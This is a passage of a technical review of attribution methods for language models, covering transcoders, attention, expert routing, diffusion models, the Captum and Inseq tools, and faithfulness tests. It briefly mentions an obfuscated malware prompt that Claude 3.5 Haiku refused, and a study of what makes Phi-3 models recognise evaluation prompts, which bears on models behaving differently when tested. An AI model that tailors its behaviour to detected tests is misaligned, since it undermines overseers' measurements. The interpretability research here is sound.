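The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the feed-forward blocks. When it replaced them in an 18-layer test model, the most probable next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference back as a constant error term. If a block outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 8, the error term is 2. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same construction and notes that the corrected copy behaves identically to the model only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input.

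Error terms can influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters by adding up the influence along all paths, using the same matrix sum as CAGE. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt tokens and 39% to error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% led back to the prompt. They also report a "completeness score", which gives partial credit for explained inputs and is different from the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.

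Error terms can hide the part an analyst wants to see. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. Transcoders have trouble imitating the model on unusual inputs. This is a serious drawback for safety research, which often focuses on such inputs.

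Analysts also remove weak nodes to make graphs readable, which has a similar effect. For another acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential learned features to save memory. *ADAG* (2026) avoids reconstruction errors by using the model's own neurons as nodes, but then has to explain neurons that may each have several meanings.

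Learned features that are switched off get no credit, because a source with an activation of zero has an edge of zero. But a switched-off feature can be the reason for an output. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names in Claude suppress "can't answer" features. The model may make up an answer about an only vaguely familiar name because a "can't answer" feature stayed off. The researchers found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and keeping all features that were active in either. An ordinary graph for one prompt wouldn't have included the features that were off for that prompt.

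### What fixed attention patterns leave out

The edges divide a feature's input exactly only if the rest of the calculation is linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on the real prompt. The graph then shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why attention moved it.

The problem appears in a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with another "Aunt". Claude completes it with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the first "Sally". The graph doesn't show the role of the first "Aunt", which helps the model find the name that followed the same word earlier.

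Suppose an attention head multiplies information worth 5 from "Sally" by an attention weight of 0.8, adding 4 to the logit of "Sally". If the attribution treats the weight as fixed, "Sally" gets a score of 4 from this head and the first "Aunt" gets 0. If removing the first "Aunt" would lower the weight to 0.1, the head would add only 0.5, so the leave-one-out score for that "Aunt" would be 3.5.

The same omission can affect maps that show only text. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) calculates scores for learned features with the attention weights fixed, then sums those scores by token. The result looks like an ordinary token-level map, but a word that matters mainly because it directs attention elsewhere may score close to zero.

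Later work from Anthropic makes the attention weights themselves eligible. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that a head computes an attention score for each pair of positions, before softmax turns the scores into weights. Apart from terms for errors and constants, this score is

attention score = Σ qᵢ × kⱼ × mᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of features i and j

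where qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the position that attends, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position that receives attention, and mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head matches the two. Credit goes to pairs of features, since neither produces the match alone.

In the Aunt Sally example, features for the names of aunts and uncles on "Sally" made a large contribution. When the researchers suppressed these features only in the attention calculation of 3–10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the original graph showed only that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the list of options. The new method showed that the heads attended to that option because of a "correct answer" feature on its text. Error terms still obscured part of how the model identified the option as correct.

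This extension has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues use learned features of the residual stream, so the edges through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. The method explains a position's attention score but does not directly explain its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all other positions.

Other researchers replace the attention layers too. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a copy with smaller, more specific attention units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users include such units as nodes in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead identifies the signals that cause attention in a single run of the original model, so it needs no copy.

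### Whether the graph describes the original model

A copy can produce the right output through a different mechanism than the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing learned features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. When they made the same change in the copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged increasingly over further layers, so short steps in a graph are better supported than long chains.

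Even an accurate graph explains only one wording of an answer. Cho and colleagues sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 300 ambiguous questions and scored learned features in the prompt for each answer. Some answers with almost the same meaning had very different scores, while some with different meanings had similar ones. The features behind "Joan Osborne sang it" may therefore differ from those behind "The singer was Joan Osborne".

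### Fifteen contributors or twelve hundred

A researcher can train a more interpretable model from the start instead of training an interpretable copy. Oskin builds small transformers with 125 million parameters whose feed-forward units compute simple logical combinations, such as "A and B" or "A and not B", where A and B are values between 0 and 1. An extra training penalty can discourage the units from being active at the same time.

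Oskin gave three models the text "The cat is much bigger" and measured how much each component directly added to the logit of "than".

| Model | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|
| Conventional transformer | about 1,200 |
| Logical units | about 31 |
| Logical units and the extra penalty | about 15 |

In the last model, the largest contributions came from a unit that responds to words like "longer" and "more" (+2.9), an attention head that reads "bigger" (+2.9), and a unit that responds to "more", "less" and "weaker" (+1.9). An analyst can state this explanation in one sentence, which is hardly possible with 1,200 contributors.

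The three counts come from three separately trained models, so they don't show that 15 contributors would be enough to explain the conventional model's prediction, or that the other 1,185 were noise. Listing only the conventional model's 15 largest contributors would leave out most of the components behind its prediction, whereas in the last model 15 contributors cover most of the contribution. The same caution applies to *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), in which a model trained to use sparse attention needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the dense GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution.

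The count also covers only the last step. The extra penalty reduced the number of contributors from 31 to 15, but it raised the average number of inputs each unit depends on from about 2 to about 15. If these averages applied to every contributor, going back one more step would give roughly 70 inputs without the penalty and 220 with it. The penalty could therefore make the explanation longer once it includes why each unit was active.

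Oskin trained each model only once and reports that the short lists appear only for predictions driven mainly by feed-forward units. After "They will never", even the last model spread its prediction over hundreds of components. The result is still evidence that the length of an explanation depends on how a model was trained as well as on the attribution method.

### Expert routing and completeness

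Some computations involve a choice between alternatives, which a gradient can't measure. In OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model that Nguyen tested, the router's selection of experts changes abruptly with the input, while the weights on the experts' outputs change smoothly.

A small example shows what this does to Integrated Gradients. Suppose the input x moves from 0 to 1, and the router uses expert A below 0.5 and expert B from 0.5 onwards:

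expert A: f = 2x

expert B: f = 2x + 3

The output rises from 0 to 5, including a jump of 3 at the switch. The gradient is 2 on both sides, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 2, which leaves out the jump. The completeness residual, the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, is 3, or 60% of the change.

If expert B is fixed along the whole path, the output rises from 3 to 5, and the score of 2 is complete. But the starting value now includes the effect of switching experts, so the score measures what x contributes given the experts selected for the real input. To score the choice of expert as well, an analyst can run the real input through both experts. Expert B gives 5 and expert A gives 2, so the choice adds 3.

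Nguyen compared the two treatments of routing on 60 questions. The residuals were added up over all generated tokens and divided by the total change in their logits. This table shows the medians for different numbers of points along the path:

| Points | Routing recomputed | Routing fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With recomputed routing, the residual was large and didn't fall steadily as the number of points increased. The 121% means the error in the scores was larger than the change in the logits. Fixing the experts reduced the median residual by about two thirds at both 50 and 200 points. It lowered the residual for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 of them at 200.

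The comparison uses the same model, questions and targets, so it is good evidence that the selection of experts causes most of the problem. Nguyen also checked the program on a linear model, where it reproduced the exact scores almost perfectly. Pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B showed a similar pattern, although neither reached a low, stable residual even with fixed routing. The remaining 17% in the main experiment may come from other curved parts of the network that need more points, or from rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic.

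Ablation doesn't have this difficulty, because it compares two actual outputs and includes any jump between them. In the small example, setting x to zero and letting the router choose again gives the full change of 5. An analyst can therefore use ablation to include routing in the effect of a prompt word, while Integrated Gradients is better suited to questions in which the experts stay fixed.

### Denoising stages in diffusion language models

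A diffusion language model generates text by refining a draft over several rounds, so it has no next token in the usual sense. Each intermediate draft is called a state, and each round is a denoising stage. In the masked version, the model starts with an answer made up of masked positions and fills them in, not necessarily from left to right. In other versions, a state can be a text with random tokens or a set of continuous numbers.

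Nguyen describes three attribution settings for these models and illustrates them with the prompt "The capital of France is", which the model completes with "Paris".

| Setting | Question | Attributed quantity | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-level | What led to this intermediate draft? | log-probability of the draft, given the prompt and earlier drafts | prompt and earlier drafts |
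| Denoising-stage | Which stage settled on "Paris"? | fall in the log-probability of "Paris" after a change to the stage | denoising stages |
| Prompt-to-output | Which prompt words led to "Paris"? | log-probability of "Paris", given the prompt | prompt |

The state-level setting resembles local next-token attribution. If the second-to-last draft already contains "Paris", that draft may receive most of the credit for the final one. Concluding from this that "France" didn't matter would repeat the self-attribution fallacy.

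Stages need a different method from words, because a stage has no embedding to set to zero. An analyst can instead skip a stage or change its noise level, then run the remaining stages. Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" is normally −0.2, but falls to −2.2 after a change to stage 3 and to −0.3 after a change to stage 8. The drops give stage 3 a score of 2.0 and stage 8 a score of 0.1, which suggests that the answer was settled at stage 3. The scores don't have to add up to any particular total, because the log-probability of the final text isn't a sum over stages. An important stage may score close to zero if a later stage can repair the damage, just as one copy of a fact may score close to zero when the prompt contains another.

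Nguyen calls the prompt-to-output setting the counterpart of span-level attribution, but the two differ in what they hold fixed. The span-level setting keeps the generated words fixed, so it measures direct influence on each of them. The prompt-to-output setting lists nothing as fixed, so changing "France" can also change the intermediate drafts, which brings the score closer to total influence.

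### Why the two-model comparison doesn't isolate the process

To see whether the generation process affects completeness, Nguyen also applied Integrated Gradients to Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model. The analysis replayed the order in which the model had originally filled in the masked positions. This order was therefore held fixed, even though none of the three diffusion settings lists it. The residual generally fell as the number of points increased:

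| Points | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 128% |
| 8 | 88% | 72% |
| 32 | 47% | 74% |
| 128 | 26% | 27% |
| 256 | 18% | 21% |
| 512 | – | 24% |
| 1,024 | – | 15% |
| 2,048 | – | 13% |

OLMoE's residual with recomputed routing showed no such steady decline. But OLMoE and Steerling-8B also differ in architecture, size and training data, so the generation process is only one possible reason for the difference. Nguyen acknowledges this and compares only the shapes of the curves, not the sizes of the residuals.

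OLMoE's own results suggest a simpler explanation. Its residual also fell steadily once the experts were fixed, even though it still generated text from left to right. In both cases, the abrupt choices, either of experts or of mask order, stay fixed along the path.

A better test would use only Steerling-8B and compare replaying the order with recomputing it at every point. If the residual became large and unstable only when the order was recomputed, the cause would be the abrupt choice of order rather than diffusion itself. A conventional left-to-right model without experts would be a useful control because it has no router whose choices could change along the path.

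## Checking a score: tool settings and faithfulness tests

Analysts who use existing software also adopt its choice of eligible features, often without noticing. Two widely available tools for language models are Captum, the library that Chang and colleagues compared with their joint search, and Inseq, a toolkit for models that generate text. Their source code shows that Nguyen is wrong about Captum's language-model interface, and only partly right about Inseq, in describing both tools as typically working in the local next-token setting, where the generated prefix can receive a score.

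### Captum when it changes the text

Captum has one class for methods that change the prompt (leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP, a surrogate method for Shapley values) and another for gradient methods. The first class alters the prompt, runs the model and records the log-probability of the first target token. It then appends that token, whatever the model would now prefer, and moves on to the next. For "Le chien est noir", the model reads:

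- the altered prompt, to score "Le";
- the altered prompt and "Le", to score "chien";
- the altered prompt and "Le chien", to score "est";
- the altered prompt and "Le chien est", to score "noir".

Captum keeps the French words unchanged in every run, including the prefix, so it scores only the prompt. It returns one set of scores for the whole response, which is Nguyen's span-level setting. Except with LIME and KernelSHAP, it also returns a set of scores for each response token, which is the prompt-conditioned setting. To make the prefix eligible, an analyst can enter it as part of the prompt, with "noir" as the only target.

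If the analyst gives no target, Captum has the model generate at most 25 tokens, so the scores cover only the beginning of a longer answer. The analyst can also supply a target that the model didn't generate. In Captum's tutorial, Llama 2 continues a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Florida, with "travel, golf, and hiking", but the tutorial then computes scores for a different continuation, "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family". These scores measure which prompt words make the supplied text more likely and don't explain why the model generated its own continuation.

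### Skipped tokens, segments and colours

By default, Captum treats every prompt token as eligible, including the start token, and replaces an absent token with token number 0. Many vocabularies reserve that number for unknown words. But in GPT-2's vocabulary it is the exclamation mark, so the default would compare each token with "!".

The skip_tokens setting excludes tokens from scoring, but it works differently in the prompt and the response. Captum keeps skipped prompt tokens in the input, fixed at their real values. In a response that the analyst supplies, Captum deletes skipped tokens before it runs the model. This is useful for removing a start token that the tokeniser has put at the front of the response, where it would separate the prompt from the answer. But if the analyst also skips commas, the model receives a response without commas, and the scores explain that altered text instead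 of the original. Captum's reference page *LLM Attribution Classes* doesn't list this setting for the response, so the behaviour depends on the installed version.

Captum's *Utilities* explains that the units can be tokens or segments that the analyst marks in a template. Captum deletes an absent segment unless the analyst supplies a replacement, and the text between segments never changes. In a prompt about a man named Dave, Captum's tutorial marks his name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. When it later applies Integrated Gradients to all the tokens of the same prompt, the highest score falls on "lives", which was part of the template's fixed text. The tutorial changes the method as well as the eligible set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but no method could have given "lives" a score with the template.

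Text outside the segments can still affect their scores if the template changes depending on which segments are present. In another example from the tutorial, the model labels a film review, and the features are four sample reviews placed before it. The template also adds an introductory line whenever at least one sample is present. The Shapley values suggest that all four samples make the correct label, "Positive", less likely, but the introductory line could contribute to these values. If this line lowered the log-probability by 1, each sample would receive −0.25 for it, even if the sample had no effect of its own.

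Captum can also vary several segments together as a group. It then shows the group's full score under every member. If "Palm Coast" and "FL" form a group that scores 2, Captum shows a 2 under each, and a reader who adds the displayed scores gets 4.

Captum leaves the scores unnormalised but scales the colours of each heatmap to the largest absolute score in it, so the same shade can stand for different values in two heatmaps. The cells show the exact numbers.

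Adding up scores over a response can hide large effects even when the numbers are correct. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives these scores for the Dave prompt, rounded here to two decimals. The last column adds them up:

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
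| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both golfing and hiking, but the smallest total effect across all three hobbies. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the city hardly mattered.

### Captum's gradient mode

In gradient mode, Captum appends the real earlier response tokens to the prompt, computes a score for every position and then discards the response tokens' scores. With Integrated Gradients at the embedding layer, this gives the same result as holding the response tokens fixed, because Captum appends the same ones to both the baseline prompt and the real prompt. The response tokens' embeddings don't change along the path between the two, so their scores are already zero before Captum discards them.

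The baseline here is the embedding of token number 0, whereas Nguyen uses a vector of zeros, so two analysts who both report "a baseline of 0" may have used different baselines.

At later layers, discarding the scores really does hide part of the attribution. The hidden state of a response token already contains information from the prompt, so it changes when the prompt changes. Suppose p is a prompt word, g is a response token, and their hidden states at some layer are

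h₁ = p and h₂ = g + p, with f = 2h₁ + 3h₂

With the response token in place, adding the prompt word raises f from 3 to 8. At the embedding layer, p receives the full 5. At the later layer, Integrated Gradients gives 2 to the prompt position and 3 to the response position. Captum discards the 3, so the prompt word seems to have less than half of its actual effect. The tutorial encourages users to try other layers, but they couldn't tell from the heatmap that part of the score is missing.

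*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a similar calculation for diffusion models. It masks the prompt, keeps the generated tokens fixed and applies Integrated Gradients to the activations of a chosen layer. The scores across all positions sum to the prompt's effect, but the scores at the prompt positions alone generally do so only at the embedding layer.

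Captum 0.8 added two more gradient methods, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, but the tutorial still describes Integrated Gradients as the only one. One of the new methods multiplies each activation by its gradient and uses no baseline, so the discarded scores usually aren't zero. At the embedding layer, this doesn't affect the scores of the prompt words.

### Inseq and the default probability

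For encoder-decoder models, Inseq has a setting called attribute_target that determines whether the generated prefix receives scores. These models, which include many translation systems, process the source text separately from the translation they generate. The setting is off by default, and the documentation warns that with it off, the results don't correctly reflect the overall importance of the input. Nguyen's description therefore fits only if the user turns the setting on.

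Most chat models are decoder-only, so they process the prompt and response as one sequence. Inseq ignores attribute_target for these models and logs a warning. Nguyen's description of the prefix as eligible fits these models better, because the prefix is part of their input.

Nguyen also gives the attributed quantity in both tools as the log-probability of the next token. That is Captum's default, but Inseq's is the probability. Whether this changes the ranking depends on the method. For a single target token, the gradient of the probability p is

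∂p/∂xᵢ = p × ∂(log p)/∂xᵢ

Switching from explaining log-probability to explaining probability multiplies every gradient-times-input score by the same p, so the order stays the same. Leave-one-out also keeps the order, because a larger drop in probability is always a larger drop in log-probability. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points, each with a different p, so the order can change. In Nguyen's experiment, its rankings for the two quantities had a correlation of only 0.47.

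| | Captum, changes to the text | Captum, gradients | Inseq, encoder-decoder | Inseq, decoder-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prefix | held fixed | fixed with Integrated Gradients at the embedding layer, hidden at later layers | no score by default | part of the input sequence |
| Default quantity | log-probability | log-probability | probability | probability |
| Special tokens | eligible unless skipped | eligible unless skipped | end token left out by default for methods with a baseline | end token left out by default for methods with a baseline |

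Inseq's end-token default matters most for translation. In NLLB-200, the end token received most of the cross-attention, and an analyst who wants to know what the token does would have to change the default.

### Finding out what a tool did from its results

An analyst can often identify the eligible set without reading any code. For a complete method, the analyst only needs to run the model a few more times and compare the sum of the scores with the differences between the outputs. In the earlier example with prompt words p and q and prefix g, a sum of 5.5 for p and q equals the output for the full input minus the output for the prefix alone, so the tool held the prefix fixed. A sum of 3.5 equals the output for the prompt alone minus the output for an empty input, so the tool deleted the prefix. A sum of 4.5 matches neither difference, which suggests that the tool hid the prefix's score.

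This check suits the text tools in the SHAP library, such as PartitionSHAP, because they estimate Shapley values. The analyst has to measure the same quantity the tool explains and replace missing words the same way the tool does. If the scores always sum to 1 or 100%, the tool has rescaled them, and the analyst needs the original values for the check.

Leave-one-out scores are not guaranteed to add up to a particular total, so for them it is better to log the text that the model receives in each run. Captum's code has an internal hook for this. If the prefix appears unchanged in every run, the tool held it fixed, and if it never appears, the tool deleted it.

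### Matching a test to a score

How to test the scores also depends on which features were eligible. A faithfulness test changes highly scored features and checks whether this affects the output more than changing other features does. Nguyen proposes that, in every setting, the test should vary only the eligible features, keep fixed whatever the analysis kept fixed, and measure the same quantity as the analysis. For example, a test of prompt-conditioned scores for the log-probability of "noir" should remove English words, leave "Le chien est" in place, and measure that log-probability.

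A deletion test starts with the full input and removes features from the highest-scoring down. An insertion test starts with all eligible features removed and restores them in the same order. Each test averages the model's output over every step, which is roughly the area under the output curve. A good ranking has a low average for deletion and a high one for insertion.

The formula f = p + 2.5q + 3g + 2pg shows what happens when a test doesn't match. The word p ranks first if the prefix g is held fixed, and q ranks first if g is deleted. The table gives the average output in a deletion test of each ranking:

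| Prefix during the test | Remove p, then q | Remove q, then p | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in place | 5.67 | 5.83 | p first |
| Deleted throughout | 2.00 | 1.50 | q first |

Each ranking outperforms the other only on the test that matches it. A researcher who scored the prompt with the prefix in place but tested it without would reject a correct ranking.

A test can also favour a method because its eligible set is larger. Suppose method A scores all three features with Shapley values and ranks them g, q, p, while method B holds g fixed and ranks p above q. If the test may delete any feature, it removes g first under A's ranking, and the output falls from 8.5 to 3.5, then to 1 and 0, for an average of 3.25. B can't rank g, so the test removes g last, and the outputs are 8.5, 5.5, 3 and 0, for an average of 4.25, which makes A look much better. But if g stays in place and only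 the prompt words vary, B has the lower average, as the first row of the table shows. A fair comparison of two methods therefore uses features that both can score, and draws its random rankings from the same features.

A faithfulness test should also replace a removed feature with the same alternative used to compute the score. If the scores compare "Bilbao" with "Paris", a test that deletes "Bilbao" measures the effect of a different change. Deletion also leaves gaps that the model may rarely have seen in training. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes testing models that write one token at a time with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input.

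### When deletion and insertion disagree

Repeated information can make the two tests prefer opposite rankings. Suppose sentences a and b both place the museum in Bilbao, and sentence c adds a separate, weaker clue:

f = 6 × (a + b − a × b) + 4c

| Order | Average output, deletion (lower is better) | Average output, insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| a, b, c | 6.0 | 5.5 |
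| a, c, b | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The order a, c, b is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. Restoring one copy of the fact adds 6, so a ranking that starts with a copy does well on insertion. Removing one copy changes nothing while the other remains, so starting with c works better for deletion. No ranking scores best on both tests, and a paper that reports only one may leave out the worse result.

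### Re-scoring a text or generating a new one

When the target is a whole response, the test can either re-score the original response or have the model generate a new one. Nguyen recommends re-scoring for span-level attribution because the scores divide up the log-probability of that exact text. The deletion tests of CAGE and FlashTrace also re-score the original. Generating a new response instead tests whether the highly scored words determine what the model will write.

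Re-scoring the original output and comparing the meanings of the outputs are different tests, and either can make a sound score look wrong if the score was meant for the other. Suppose removing the word "please" from a prompt makes the model write "Le chien est de couleur noire" instead of "Le chien est noir". The log-probability of the original sentence may drop considerably, although the meaning is the same. In that case, re-scoring would support a high score for "please", but comparing meanings would not.

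The opposite can happen with "French", whose prompt-conditioned score for "noir" can correctly be zero. If the test removes "French" and the model generates its answer again, the whole answer may come out in English. That test measures total influence, so its result would wrongly count against a score for direct influence.

The same test takes more computation on diffusion models, since re-scoring an answer means running the whole denoising chain. If the eligible features are denoising stages, the test has to change the stages, because removing words from the prompt doesn't test the scores for the stages.

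### Good rankings with poor totals

Nguyen ran deletion and insertion tests on the Integrated Gradients scores for OLMoE. The scores' totals were far from complete because of the model's expert routing. All tokens were eligible, and the tests changed 12 positions. For each target, Nguyen compared the scores' ranking with five random rankings.

| Test | Targets on which the ranking beat random ones | Correlation between completeness error and advantage over random |
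|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 91% | −0.26 |
| Insertion | 78% | −0.22 |

The negative correlations mean that rankings tended to do slightly worse when the completeness error was larger. The link is weak, since squaring the correlations suggests that the error accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranks of the deletion results and 5% in those of the insertion results.

Completeness depends only on the sum of the scores, while these faithfulness tests depend only on their order, so scores can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose three features have effects of 6, 3 and 1 that simply add up. Scores of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 rank the features correctly but add up to only half the total effect, while scores of 1, 3 and 6 have the right total but the wrong order.

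Nguyen concludes that judging the scores by completeness would reject rankings that the matched test shows to be correct. However, the test shows only that these rankings are better than random, and a ranking can beat five random ones and still put several important words in the wrong place.

The start token may also have helped the rankings do well on the deletion test. It received much of the attribution on template tokens, so it probably ranked high for many targets. If changing it disrupts the model's predictions in general, a ranking that puts it first could do well even if it orders the words poorly. Repeating the test with the template held fixed, and only the question and prefix varied, would show how much of the 91% depends on this effect.

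### Soft perturbation

Deletion tests remove whole tokens and use only the order of the scores. Soft perturbation tests also use the size of the scores. They rescale each score to a number s between 0 and 1 and erase part of the token's embedding at random. The version that resembles deletion sets each coordinate to zero with probability s, so the output should fall sharply if the scores are good. The version that resembles insertion keeps each coordinate with probability s, so good scores should keep the output close to the original.

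The eligible set can distort these tests more than it distorts ordinary deletion. A program may give every excluded token a score of zero. The deletion version then leaves the generated prefix intact, as it should for prompt-conditioned scores, but the insertion version erases it. The output degrades so much that the prompt scores look poor even if they are accurate. To match the analysis, the program has to leave the excluded tokens intact in both versions.

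A single large score can have a similar effect. If the start token scores 10 and two words score 1 and 0.5, dividing each score by the maximum gives 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The deletion version then erases all of the start token's embedding but only about 10% and 5% of the words' embeddings, so the result depends almost entirely on the start token.

### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Even a ranking that passes a matched test may be useless for another purpose. Nguyen cites a proof by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) that certain attribution methods can do no better than random guessing on some clearly defined tasks. One such task is identifying spurious features, which a model uses although they have no real connection to the answer. Another is algorithmic recourse, which means finding which change to a person's data would lead to a better decision for them.

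The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. The model itself can be as complicated as a neural network.

Two functions of a single feature illustrate the problem with recourse:

f₁ = x

f₂ = 3x − 2x²

Both f₁ and f₂ go from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the real input x = 1. Because x is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be 1 for both functions. But raising x to 1.1 increases f₁ to 1.1 and lowers f₂ to 0.88, so the score doesn't show whether a small increase in x will raise the output. A deletion test wouldn't reveal this, because setting x back to 0 lowers both functions by 1, which matches the score.

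Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients isn't complete on OLMoE, so the theorem doesn't cover it there. But this doesn't make the scores any safer for recourse. Leave-one-out isn't complete in general either, yet it also gives x a score of 1 for both functions. The theorem shows only that completeness and linearity don't guarantee success, not that complete methods always fail. Someone who needs recourse should test the proposed change directly.

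### A reporting checklist

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) investigates which parts of a prompt lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to recognise it as a test. The researchers placed each of 300 prompts inside instructions to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They applied Integrated Gradients with 50 points to the difference between the two words' logits. They set the gradients of the surrounding instructions to zero so that only the original prompt was scored.

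Setting these gradients to zero hides the instructions' scores. It amounts to holding the instructions fixed only if their embeddings also keep their real values along the whole path. Suppose e is the phrase "Question 4 of 20", u is another phrase in the prompt and w stands for the instructions:

f = 4we + 3u

If w varies and the analyst hides its score, e gets 2 and u gets 3. If w stays fixed, e gets 4 and u still gets 3, which reverses their ranking. An analyst who wants to know what triggers the answer "Evaluation" under these instructions should hold the instructions fixed.

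A report of such an analysis could contain the following entries. The list has separate entries for fixed features and for the test, unlike the Shapley Card.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target | the choice between "Evaluation" and "Deployment" at the final position |
| Attributed quantity | logit of "Evaluation" minus logit of "Deployment" |
| Eligible features | tokens of the original prompt |
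| Held fixed | surrounding instructions, start token and template markers |
| Hidden or deleted | nothing |
| Baseline | all-zero embeddings for the eligible tokens, real embeddings for the rest |
| Method | Integrated Gradients, 50 points, with the software version |
| Units and scaling | one score per token, summed over its embedding, not rescaled |
| Total and error | change in the logit difference, and how far the scores' sum is from it |
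| Test | remove prompt tokens by rank, keep the instructions and measure the same logit difference |

In the small example, the scores of 4 and 3 add up to the total of 7. If the analyst had hidden the instructions instead, the reported scores of 2 and 3 would add up to only 5, and the error entry would show the missing 2.
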